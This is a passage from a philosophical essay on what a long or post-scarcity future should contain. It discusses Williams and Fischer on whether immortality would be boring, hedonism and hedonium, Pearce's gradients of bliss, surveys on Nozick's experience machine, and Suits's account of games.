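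Williams did not definitely say in this last step that the changed woman would be somebody else, though readers often take him to mean that. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman complains that Williams never explains what relation must hold between a person's present and future desires. If they had to be identical, the argument would wrongly apply to ordinary lives too, since people acquire new aims and still regard their later years as their own. Editable minds make the question harder, because they could change in an afternoon as much as people now change in decades.

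### Fischer's two kinds of pleasure

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in 1994. In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), the Polish translation of his paper, he first objects that Williams asked for something utterly absorbing at every moment of eternity, as though an endless life had to consist of a single activity. Fischer sees no reason why such a life couldn't mix friendship, love, family, thought, art, exercise and the pleasures of the senses, as good lives do now. Any one of these might become dull if a person did nothing else.

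He also sees no reason why an endless life must be absorbing all the time. When people call an activity endlessly fascinating, they may mean that it reliably holds their interest or that it is full of interesting moments. They hardly ever mean that they could do it for ever and find every moment fascinating, yet Williams seems to require this. Mortal lives can be well worth living even with long stretches of boredom, and even of pain. *Life Is Good*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls it a double standard to hold immortal lives to a stricter test, and gives the example of a dedicated physician who still has to fill in insurance forms.

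Fischer then divides pleasures into self-exhausting and repeatable ones. After a self-exhausting pleasure, a person does not want it again, even much later. Some of these pleasures simply disappoint. Others satisfy completely, and his example is a person afraid of heights who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that they can overcome the fear. The climber may be proud and deeply happy at the top but never want to climb another mountain. Fischer thinks winning a race or a prize is often like this. A repeatable pleasure also satisfies fully at the time, but the person wants it again, though not necessarily at once. His examples are sex, fine food and wine, and beautiful music.

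Fischer thinks people should spread repeatable pleasures out and not repeat them obsessively or mechanically, according to the philosophy website Against Professional Philosophy (2020). Williams's argument would succeed only if every pleasure eventually exhausted itself, and Fischer finds no good reason to believe this. The humanist Corliss Lamont gave the example of water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years.

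According to *Body Pleasure* (2017), an essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, pain can come at any time, but pleasure usually requires an appetite, and appetites take time to reset. This helps to explain why water is such a good example, since thirst spaces out the pleasure of drinking without any planning. Fischer puts music and food in the same class, but the body regularly renews the appetite for food and does nothing similar for the wish to hear a particular sonata.

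The boundary between Fischer's classes of pleasure also varies from person to person. He allows that winning a race leaves some people wanting another. The LessWrong commenter muflax reported listening to one song about 4,000 times in a row after discovering it, which breaks Fischer's rule about spacing. But muflax also reported having watched over 90 per cent of the anime that looked remotely interesting, and rarely being able to enjoy any more. Fischer relies on ordinary experience of this kind, and experiments on repeated pleasures are needed to show how general it is.

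Even if Fischer is right, he has shown only that such pleasures could keep some people from tedium for ever. That is a good reason to permit them and to think that someone who chose them need not be making a mistake. In a later paper with Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, he denied that pleasures are necessary for having a reason to go on living, so he gives no support to the claim that every good life must include them.

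### Answers to Fischer

Gorman defends Williams against the charge of a double standard. On Gorman's reading, Williams is worried about a crisis that would overtake anyone who lived long enough, and he doesn't demand that immortals escape ordinary boredom. If a person has a finite number of categorical desires and satisfies each in a finite time, they will all run out in an endless life. The person would then feel a special kind of boredom, an emotional response to having nothing left to live for. Mortals face the same danger but usually die before it arrives.

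This makes the argument fairer, but it depends on the premise that every desire runs out, which Fischer denies. Gorman discusses Fischer's repeatable pleasures in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row will probably be bored by the fifth viewing and enjoy the film again a few months later. By the hundredth viewing, they may have found everything in it worth attending to. Waiting between viewings relieves only the temporary boredom. Gorman calls the permanent kind insurmountable and fears that a whole life might come to feel like the hundredth viewing.

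Gorman argues that meals and kisses would not prevent boredom, because boredom depends on whether people see something interesting and worthwhile to do, not just something pleasant. Bored people do often turn down treats, but the argument doesn't show that simple pleasures can't themselves seem worthwhile. MrMind insisted that he valued the activities as well as the pleasure they gave him, and a person who regards dinner with friends as one of the best things in life already sees something interesting and worthwhile to do. The film comparison also fits some pleasures better than others. A film has a limited number of details to notice, but the pleasure of drinking water doesn't depend on discovering anything new about it.

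Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin extend this reply to art and people. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, had imagined an immortal who has seen billions of great paintings and got everything he could out of them. They answer that Kagan treats a painting as a piece of information, and that it would be very odd to say the same of one's friends. This seems right about friends but is less clear about paintings, since many visitors leave a gallery feeling that they have had enough, and a return visit helps some more than others.

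Gorman also doubts that such pleasures could give anyone a reason to want billions more years. Williams would have agreed, because he classed wanting food as a conditional desire. His critics dispute this classification, and the podcast Mortality Matters credits Bradley and McDaniel with the objection that no single kind of desire can do everything his argument requires. But a civilisation deciding what to enjoy can leave this dispute open, because Williams was asking what could make a person want to go on living at all. A conditional desire is enough to give someone who will be alive tomorrow anyway a good reason to want dinner.

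### Forgetting

People might also make a self-exhausting pleasure repeatable by forgetting it. The blog post *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014) takes its title from a story by Neil Gaiman, in which a character claims that ornamental carp remember only about thirty seconds. If so, two fish that have shared a pool for a hundred years can still have the pleasure of meeting for the first time, again and again. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a slower version, in which people live so long that they forget having satisfied their old desires and pursue them again. One reader of *Complex Novelty* planned to delete some memories and relive the twenty-first century in a simulation.

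Gorman has several doubts about this. Memory is selective, and people may be least likely to forget what interested them most. Someone relearning chess may also find the effort futile if he knows that he once mastered it and tired of it. Gorman compares him to a patient whose therapist can offer only a pill that erases some memories so that old enjoyments feel fresh. A stronger pill could also erase the knowledge of having taken it, but it would change the person's mental life so much that whoever enjoyed the chess might be someone else.

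Simple pleasures largely avoid these problems. People remember that they have drunk water before, and they enjoy the next glass just as much. This gives repeatable pleasures an advantage over both forgetting and continual growth for anyone who wants to remain the same person over a very long life.

Gorman concludes that a few people might enjoy living for ever, but nobody can know in advance that they are one of them. This is a serious warning about an irrevocable choice. It applies less to MrMind's request, because he asked to keep an option and could stop dancing if it ever bored him.

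### How much of the future they could fill

Yudkowsky is less hostile to the body than MrMind's complaint suggests. In *Sensual Experience*, another of his essays from December 2008, he blames some of the disconnection of modern life on tasks such as office work, which people didn't evolve to do and which barely engage their senses. He thinks even the most realistic video game offers far less to the senses than running from a real tiger, and leaves the player's brain underused. He and MrMind would both keep running as a pleasure, and would object to a future spent solving abstract problems at a desk.

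They want it for different reasons, though. MrMind wants to run with the body he has, for as long as he likes. Yudkowsky wants activities that take up more of the mind, and he would accept new senses or more complicated challenges if they did this better. His essay supports the idea that every good life should engage the senses richly, but it doesn't support including any particular simple pleasure, such as scratching an itch.

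The claim that simple pleasures should fill most of the future has the least support. The closest to support is MrMind's statement that some people, once they are happy enough, need no more and could stay that way for ever. He gave himself as an example but didn't claim that everyone is like this. Fischer's rule about spacing pleasures counts against the claim. If a pleasure lasts an hour and the appetite for it takes a day to return, it can occupy at most one hour in every twenty-five, so a person would need twenty-five such pleasures in strict rotation to fill all the time. MrMind listed eleven, though he said there were more. With fewer than twenty-five, something else has to fill the gaps. Fischer proposes a varied mixture, and in his abstract he claims freedom from boredom only for a sufficiently diverse and appropriately distributed package of experiences.

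People with editable minds could make their hunger return as soon as they finished a meal. But someone who would do that to get more pleasure has little reason to keep the meal, since acting directly on the brain would produce the pleasure without the cooking, chewing or waiting.

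## Pleasure as the only thing to maximise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry concludes that if only pleasure makes a life better in itself, relationships, achievements and knowledge matter only through the pleasure they contain or cause. The same goes for cooking, eating and art. Complexity and novelty would be useful only because people tire of simple things. A civilisation that could produce pleasure directly, in minds that never tired of it, could then give up meals, complexity and novelty without regret.

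Hedonists need not be devoted to luxury. As Heathwood (2013) explains in *Hedonism*, they also value the pleasures of solving a problem or helping a friend, and they usually recommend these over sensual pleasures because they last longer and do less damage. Hedonists have also long recognised that some people enjoy life most when they aim at other things for their own sake. But this advice is for people with present-day brains, and would no longer apply once engineers could supply lasting pleasure without harmful after-effects.

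The main argument for hedonism starts with an imagined person who has knowledge, friends and achievements but is completely unmoved by them. It is hard to believe that these things do her any good. The same argument applies to complex novelty. If a mind solved ever deeper problems for a million years and felt nothing, it would be odd to say that this had been good for it. Hedonists also offer an explanation for why so many people disagree. Someone who always gets pleasure from great art may come to regard the art itself as the benefit, when it is only a very reliable means to pleasure.

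The example of the unmoved mind is persuasive, but it shows only that learning is worthless to someone who doesn't enjoy it. If two people are equally happy, the one who is also learning might still be better off, as hybrid theorists would say.

The argument is also about what benefits a person, whereas a civilisation has to decide what would make the world better. Heathwood points out that there is no similar argument about what makes a universe better, since nothing could move or bore a universe. He cites the philosopher W. D. Ross's comparison of two universes with equal totals of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first much better, but the two would be equally good if only the total of pleasure counted.

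### Hedonium

The researcher Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium" in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Hedonium is computronium (matter turned into highly efficient computing hardware) optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and its opposite, dolorium, produces the most pain. Shulman argued, from the energy each would need, that if a civilisation spent even a modest part of a galaxy's resources on either, all the pleasure and pain of life on Earth would be negligible in the total. He was working out what follows for utilitarians who add up pleasure and subtract pain, and he didn't urge anyone to build hedonium. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* page, some writers use "utilitronium" to mean the same thing, while others use it for matter optimised for whatever they think ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

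What hedonium would experience depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think pleasure is a single kind of feeling, like a taste. Hedonium could then consist of that feeling alone. Others think an experience is pleasant because the person likes or wants it. Heathwood supports this second view by imagining a creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure but is in no way attracted to it, and asking whether it could really be enjoying itself. If he is right, hedonium would have to contain minds that like something. That would make it slightly less simple than people tend to picture it, though it could still consist of one moment of liking repeated throughout a galaxy.

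Some of Shulman's readers doubted that the prospect was good. One cared more about preventing dolorium than about producing hedonium, and so was less interested in making sure that there would be a large future. Another expected that groups who spent their resources on bliss would lose out to groups who spent them on reproduction. The same reader added that if powerful groups did want hedonium, rivals could threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from them. A hedonist can accept these reasons for caution and still regard hedonium as the ideal.

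### Push-pin, poetry and the oyster

Bentham wrote that, "prejudice apart", the children's game of push-pin has the same value as music and poetry. He meant that the source of a pleasure makes no difference to its value. On this view, a future of uniform bliss would be no worse for containing no poetry. But if poetry turned out to produce the most intense pleasure for the resources used, the same view would recommend creating as many readers of it as possible.

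Critics called hedonism a doctrine fit for swine, and Mill replied that an intellectual pleasure is worth more in itself than a bodily one of the same intensity and duration. In *Utilitarianism*, he counts one pleasure as much higher than another if people who know both choose it even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other.

Peer's edited tastes make him a doubtful judge, and hedonium makes Mill's test even harder to apply. A mind that has only ever known bliss can't compare it with anything. A person could try hedonium for an afternoon and compare it with other pleasures. But Mill said that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher, and a defender of hedonium could say the same of anyone who tried it and went back to poetry. Without an independent way to tell which capacity is missing,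 the judges can't settle the matter.

The philosopher Roger Crisp wrote the best-known version of the choice between a human life and an oyster's. The human is the composer Joseph Haydn, who had great success and died at 77. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains a thousandth of a unit, Haydn's total is 77,000, which the oyster passes after 77 million years. Counting Haydn's pleasures a hundred times over because of their quality raises this to 7.7 billion years, and any other finite multiplier would likewise only delay the point at which the oyster overtakes him.

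In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick complained that nobody had said how much higher Mill's higher pleasures are, or whether enough of a lower one could outweigh them. Mill's test suggests that no amount could. That would favour Haydn, but it would also commit a civilisation to giving up any number of warm baths for one slightly better string quartet. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that if two pleasures are equal in amount but unequal in value, something besides pleasure seems to account for the difference, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

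The oyster case is also a problem for people who reject hedonism. Heathwood notes that if innocent bodily pleasure has some positive value, and that value keeps adding up, enough of it will outweigh everything else. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist, proposed a similar case in 1927 and accepted that the oyster-like life would be better. To avoid his conclusion, one must deny either that such pleasures keep adding up or that they can be weighed against other goods.

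Hedonium is in some ways more attractive than the oyster's life, partly because people usually imagine it as intense, while the oyster's pleasure is faint. But Shulman defined hedonium by how much pleasure it produces for the energy it uses. If faint pleasures needed less energy for the same total, the best hedonium would be an enormous number of beings with pleasures as faint as the oyster's.

Mill's view may not rule out a future of simple bliss. He would certainly rank a galaxy of people enjoying warm baths below a galaxy of philosophers. But if engineers could produce the delight of understanding a proof in minds that had not understood one, his theory might imply that we should fill the galaxy with that delight. He could avoid this conclusion only if nobody can have intellectual pleasures without using their intellect.

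### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The British philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, proposed a future that is blissful but not uniform. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto from 1995, he argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. People's moods would still rise and fall with what happened to them, but even the worst would be a state of well-being. He calls these moods "gradients of bliss".

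The idea uses the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of a person's mood to return to a set-point. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that looks for a defensible form of permanent happiness, notes that some people are lucky to be born with a high set-point. Pearce would raise everyone's set-point while still letting their mood rise and fall around it.

The table shows the difference with invented mood scores, where zero is neutral. Pearce's scheme adds 20 to each current score, while uniform bliss sets every score to 30.

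| Event | Mood now | Pearce's scheme | Uniform bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning one's hand | −8 | 12 | 30 |
| A dull afternoon | −1 | 19 | 30 |
| A visit from a friend | 6 | 26 | 30 |

Under Pearce's scheme the visit still feels 14 points better than the burn, as it does today, so a person can still tell from their moods which to seek and which to avoid. In uniform bliss the difference is zero, so the person would have no felt reason to take their hand off the stove or give up a failed theory. *Wireheading Done Right* describes a related danger in stimulant drugs, whose euphoria reinforces whatever the user is doing, so that people may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours.

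A strict maximiser would still prefer the last column, because every score in it is higher. Pearce's defenders can reply that a society of people who can't notice mistakes won't last long enough to enjoy itself. That reply is strong in most circumstances but weak in a solved world, where machines could watch the stove and check the theories. There, defenders of gradients have to argue that it is good for minds to respond to what happens to them, whether or not responding is useful, and that argument is no longer purely hedonist.

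Low points in Pearce's scheme also might not be free of suffering. Derek Parfit held that what pains have in common is that people don't want them while they are having them. If a burn at 12 points makes someone pull their hand away because they want the feeling to stop, it is a pain on Parfit's account, whatever its score. Pearce could answer that a person can prefer a better wine without disliking the one in their glass. This is plausible for dull afternoons but harder to imagine for a burn.

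Pearce's proposal is compatible with most of the others because it settles how good people feel but not what they do. Yudkowsky could go on to harder mathematics and MrMind could keep dancing. The drawback is that grief would feel better than most happiness does today. Nozick thought people want some experiences that are quite unlike happiness, such as being profoundly moved by tragedy. He wrote that they want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". A parent who felt well on the day of their child's funeral would be better off by Pearce's standard, but many parents would not want to feel that way.

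### Nozick's machine

The experience machine is the most influential objection to hedonism. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a user who floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so the user has no need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, which would mean that they care about something besides how their lives feel.

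He gave several reasons for the refusal. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had been in the tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines its users to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

Nozick then imagined further machines to supply whatever the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine makes its user brave or kind, and a result machine brings about any change in the world that its user would have made. He found these disturbing too, because he thought they would live people's lives for them. A solved world is much like a result machine that serves everyone, so anyone who shares his worry should object to such a world as well as to the experience machine.

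In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, the user plugs in for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines. He added the example of a man whose wife, children and admirers all secretly despise him, though he never finds out. Few parents would want that life for their child, however pleasant it was. Nozick also held that people want contact with reality because it is important, and that its importance doesn't come only from their wanting it.

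Users of the experience machine can have as much novelty and complexity as they like, and can even discover, or seem to discover, new theorems. The thought experiment therefore tests whether experience has to be connected to reality. It provides little evidence on whether simple bliss would be worse than a varied illusion.

### Asking people whether they would plug in

For decades, philosophers took it as a fact that nearly everyone would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario. He asked students whether they would want to leave if they learned that their lives so far had been a simulation. The samples were small; *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports 24 students for each version. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only three of the 24 chose it. The Internet Encyclopedia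 of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* cites this 13 per cent result without mentioning the prison. The omission makes the result look more damaging to Nozick than it is, because people can value reality and still prefer a simulation to prison.

The other versions are more informative. Some students were told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and others were told nothing about their real lives. Students were no more willing to leave for the life in Monaco than for the unspecified one. When students were told that their real lives were quite unlike the ones they knew, 59 per cent preferred to stay. If people cared mainly about reality, most should have left, and if they cared mainly about pleasure, more should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, which would make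 people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

The philosopher Dan Weijers tested this more carefully in a survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students, published as *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Given Nozick's original case, 66 of 79 students chose reality, so only 16 per cent would plug in. He then changed the story in stages:

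- Removing distracting details raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points.
- Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of the student, added 12 points.
- Saying that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, and had most of his best experiences there, added another 12.

In the final version of the story, about 55 per cent of 77 students thought that Boris should choose the machine. With so few students, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 43 to 66 per cent, so there may be no majority either way. Only the last change to the story directly targeted status quo bias, though choosing for someone else probably reduces that bias too. Status quo bias therefore seems to account for 12 to 24 percentage points of a shift of about 40. Much of the rest came from students who had not accepted the terms of the story. Of those who refused Nozick's machine,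 34 per cent gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) tested philosophers on several versions of the thought experiment and found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 per cent had misread or embellished the case, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

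Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of their respondents would accept a machine, while 53 per cent would accept a pill that gave the same kind of pleasure. The difference suggests that tanks and electrodes put people off. But the pill leaves its users in the real world with their friends and their work, which makes it closer to Pearce's proposal than to Nozick's machine. The larger figure is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up for pleasure.

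The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that a preference for the status quo need not be a bias, because people reasonably want to keep what they already value, including the people they know. Weijers tested this with American adults recruited online. Of 140 respondents, 42 per cent thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a much-improved machine. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them thought it best to accept. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he concluded that people matter more to us than reality does. His result fits that reading, but it also fits hedonism, because life outside the machine would be much less pleasant without family and friends.

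Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, objected that all these machines offer a rich life and not just pleasure, so accepting one doesn't make a person a hedonist. She described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world. When she asked respondents at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, only 5.3 per cent said yes.

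Inglis's survey comes closest to asking about hedonium. The result is striking, but it comes from a single study. The comparison with heroin may have led people to picture addicts, and some may have assumed that a life without variety would be boring, although her description rules out boredom. Her question was also about everyone at once, so respondents may have judged whether it would be right to bring this future about rather than whether it would be good for those who lived in it.

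### What hedonists can answer

Hedonists can use the surveys to weaken Nozick's argument. In its strongest form, the argument is that most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable in itself. But if many people refuse the machine out of habit, mistrust or duty to their families, their refusals can be explained without assuming that reality has this value. Hedonists can also say that contact with reality usually leads to pleasure in the long run, so people have good reason to develop an attachment to it that persists even in imaginary cases where it no longer increases their pleasure.

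Some philosophers have tried to rescue the objection by comparing a life of real love and discovery with one that feels exactly the same but takes place in a machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) put a comparison of this kind to people, and more than 90 per cent said that a stranger should choose the real life. He did not let them answer that the two were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss a further difficulty in *Freebie Problem*. Choosing reality means giving up no pleasure in this comparison, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it just in case. The answer therefore doesn't show how much people value reality.

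The surveys don't support hedonism either. A hedonist must hold that reality has no value in itself, so keeping it isn't worth even a small loss of pleasure. Yet about 45 per cent of Weijers's students thought Boris should give up pleasure for reality, even in the version designed to remove bias. Those who chose the machine may also have valued reality, but less than the pleasure on offer. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. Nozick's argument is no longer a decisive refutation of hedonism, but his example of the deceived husband and father is still a serious problem for it. A hedonist can insist that a deception the man doesn't know about can't harm him, but must then accept that his life went as well as it felt to him.

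Nozick's objection is also narrower than its use against hedonism suggests. He objected to spending the rest of one's life in the machine, but not to a limited stay, which might teach people something or give them pleasures that were "quite acceptable in limited doses". The surveys likewise offered a permanent choice between two complete lives, and Inglis asked about a future containing nothing but bliss. None of these respondents had considered a civilisation that put part of its resources into bliss and left everyone else in contact with the world.

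## Games and chosen purposes

People who stay out of Nozick's machine still need something to do. In a solved world, no practical task would require them, so they would do only what they wanted to do for its own sake. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that they would spend their time playing games.

Bernard Suits made the argument in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero comes from Aesop's fable. As the New Statesman (2019) retells it, the Grasshopper has played games all summer and now faces starvation, but he won't give up the activity he values most. He describes a Utopia in which machines respond to thought, so anyone who wants a house need only think of one. Therapy has cured every mental disturbance, and people know everything there is to know. Christopher Yorke's doctoral thesis, *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2019), quotes Suits's reason for expecting such a world: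 "we work so that we won't have to work". Every job aims at its own completion, so enough successful work would leave no work to do. Anyone who then built a house by hand would be choosing a slow method over an instant one, and Suits would count that as playing a game.

### What makes an activity a game

Suits disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used games as his main example of something nobody can define, because they seem to share only overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), Suits gave a four-part definition of games, which golf illustrates well.

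A game needs a goal that one could describe to someone who had never heard of the game, such as a ball being in a cup. Reaching this goal isn't the same as winning, since a runner who cuts across the infield may cross the finishing line first without winning the race. A game also needs constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient means of reaching the goal. A golfer, for example, may hit the ball with a club but may not carry it. Someone who breaks these rules by dropping the ball into the cup by hand isn't playing golf, whereas someone who ignores advice such as "keep your eye on the ball" is still playing golf, but badly.

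Suits called the last part the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for game. Players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. An essay in The Marginalian (2026) rightly treats this as the crucial part, since people accept inefficient means for many other reasons. In *What Is a Game?* (1967), Suits imagines a man who sees someone about to murder the sleeping Professor Snooze. He could shoot the attacker, but he believes killing is always wrong, so he runs to grab the weapon and arrives too late. He has a goal and gives up the best means to it, but he is not playing a game, because he accepts the limit on moral grounds.

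Suits also invented two travellers, Smith and Jones, who are both going from A to C and learn of a rule against passing through B. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and would like to abolish the rule. Jones has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get there before Robinson does without passing through B, and without the rule he would have no race.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, using a club is an inefficient way to get a ball into a cup. But as Suits pointed out, a golfer wants to do it in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is by definition a swing of the club, so nothing could be more efficient for that purpose. His later definition therefore measures inefficiency against the simple goal of having the ball in the cup. This means a golfer can try as hard as possible to win, even though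 nobody needed the ball to be there.

This covers many activities that nobody now calls games. Peer's carving probably qualifies, since he could presumably copy a finished table leg as often as he liked but uses the lathe anyway. In the Grasshopper's Utopia, mending the kitchen sink and doing scientific research would also qualify. Yorke calls these "games-by-default", as opposed to "games-by-design" such as golf.

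Even so, the definition doesn't cover everything people could do in a solved world. Sitting in the sun with a friend involves no obstacles, and there is no obvious reason why better machines would end it. Suits also held that Utopians would neither make art nor be interested in it. Archer and Wildman, in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, answer that playing some games requires engaging with works of art, and that a single work may be both a game and a work of art. Play would probably become much more important in a solved world, but Suits exaggerated when he claimed it would fill people's whole lives.

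### What difficulty is worth

Suits thought people play games to develop and use abilities they rarely need in ordinary life. Someone who likes to race can run for a bus, but only when she is late. If she leaves home late on purpose so that she has to run, she has invented a game. A good golf swing is useful only in golf, so nobody would have developed one without the game. This explains why people enjoy games, but not why that enjoyment would be worth more than the enjoyment Peer gets at his lathe, or more than bliss.

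The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka offered a reason in a 2006 paper on games and the good. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, quotes his central claim that "difficult activities are as such good". Hurka starts from the common belief that achievement makes a life better. Getting a result counts as an achievement only if it was difficult, so rules that make a worthless result difficult to get can create something valuable. Getting a ball into a cup in three strokes from four hundred yards may be worth something, even though a ball in a cup is worth nothing. But a game that nobody can succeed at gives its players no achievement either, so a good game must be difficult but possible, and the right level of difficulty depends on the player.

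Difficulty seems to be worth little, since anyone can add it to a task. Washing up is harder with one hand, but few people would say that doing it this way improved their lives. Hurka can answer that an achievement needs skill and planning, which one-handed washing up hardly requires. That is a good answer, but it makes the value depend on the skill and planning rather than the difficulty itself.

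Hurka also held that success in a game is less admirable than equally difficult success at something that does great good. A doctor who ends an epidemic, for example, does something difficult and also saves lives. In a solved world there would be no epidemics left to end, so games would offer the best achievements still available, though these would be less admirable than the doctor's. That is no reason to want epidemics back, but it means Suits was wrong to call a life of games "the ideal of existence" if he meant that nothing would be lost.

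C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, thinks that many players don't care much about achievement. What he calls a striving player takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle, pursues it wholeheartedly for an evening and then drops it. In Twister, one of his examples, the fun is in falling over, but nobody enjoys the fall unless they were really trying to stay up. Another example is a couple who play board games against each other and are equally good. One of them finds a strategy guide and decides not to read it because it would spoil a close contest, a choice that would be foolish if winning were the point.

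Nguyen's account explains how people can care about a goal they know to be arbitrary, such as getting a golf ball into a cup. It also suggests how playing differs from what happened to Peer. A player chooses an aim and can choose to stop pursuing it, but Peer's exoself gave him a passion for carving that he can't give up until the program replaces it. People with editable minds could install the wish to win much more firmly than any player has it now, and might then be unable to give it up.

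Nguyen's account is harder to apply to Suits's Utopia, though. Taking on a game's aims may be refreshing partly because it gives players a break from aims they can't drop. Today's players go home to jobs, families and other things they care about in earnest, but a Utopian who finished one game would have little to return to except another game.

### Which games would last

Suits feared that his Utopians would go mad or kill themselves from boredom, and he urged people to begin "devising these wonderful games now", but he never described one. Yorke infers that Suits did not think mending sinks would keep the Utopians from boredom, or there would have been no hurry to design anything else. Yorke also rejects the choice between games and suicide as a false one, since boredom alone rarely drives people to kill themselves and the Utopians might learn to be calmly, even contentedly, bored.

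Yorke tries to work out by elimination what the wonderful games could be. Suits said that nobody in Utopia can suffer harm or wrong, which seems to exclude boxing and also Diplomacy, a board game in which players have to deceive one another. The games must not be boring either. In a passage on the philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Yorke rules out games with a known best strategy, such as tic-tac-toe, and games of pure chance, such as Snakes and Ladders, because the players have no real decisions to make. He even rules out chess, since people with endless time to study would eventually learn everything about it. He concludes that we can't imagine the games that remain, and so have no reason to believe that a life spent playing them would be ideal.

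Danaher thinks this excludes far too much. In Utopia, doctors could repair a boxer's injuries, and nobody is lying in Diplomacy if all the players expect deception. A game that becomes boring once people have solved it can entertain them until then, and a civilisation could keep inventing new ones. Even if a computer has solved a game, people may be unable to learn the solution. In 2007 a Canadian team proved by computer that draughts is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, but nobody can memorise the proof, and people still play.

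Suits himself saw some value in games of chance because he thought they call on hope and fear, which bored people lack. That might make them more useful in Utopia than Yorke allows, but only if the players had something to gain or lose.

Yorke's case against chess overlooks the opponent. A puzzle stays as it is while the solver improves, but an opponent can improve too. Chess ratings show the effect. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

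1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 0.76 per game, and equal players can expect 0.5 each, whether they are beginners or champions. If two equal players studied for a thousand years and improved at the same rate, their games would be as close as before.

This could go on until both players played perfectly. Two people who understand tic-tac-toe draw every time, and rivalry cannot make their games interesting again. Contests can therefore stay interesting for longer than puzzles, as long as the players cannot play perfectly. People with editable minds would have to avoid becoming intelligent enough to play their favourite games perfectly.

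Suits described what he called open games, in which the players aim to keep the game going rather than reach an end point, as when two people try to make a table-tennis rally last. They have nothing to solve, and they can vary their shots whenever the rally becomes too easy. Such games are familiar, which weakens Yorke's claim that we can't imagine what Utopians would play. But the fact that these games could continue for ever doesn't show that anyone would want them to.

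In his 2018 article, Yorke raises a problem specific to editable bodies. Basketball works because people's heights and reach fall within a fairly narrow range, so a hoop can be set at a height that makes scoring difficult but possible. If players could wish themselves into any body, no height would be right. He accepts that they could solve this by agreeing not to change their bodies, which means that the rules would have to govern players' bodies as well as their actions.

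Danaher's case for a utopia of games is more modest than Suits's, and more convincing. He had always pictured people in it doing many of the activities that motivate them now, but for fun instead of from necessity. He doubts that all striving for practical ends would disappear, because people who no longer have to work for food and shelter soon find that they need status. But he thinks Yorke's criticism doesn't refute the basic idea that people would be better off playing games than securing the necessities of life. That idea only requires games to be better than drudgery, and most people would agree that they are.

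### Better work

Yudkowsky is suspicious of the idea of a future without work. In *High Challenge*, another essay in his series on fun theory, he discusses the common prediction that machines will do everything and people will play computer games. He argues that games also take effort, so if effort is the problem, people will want programs to play the difficult parts for them, and will eventually stare for ever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He suggests aiming to replace low-quality work with high-quality work.

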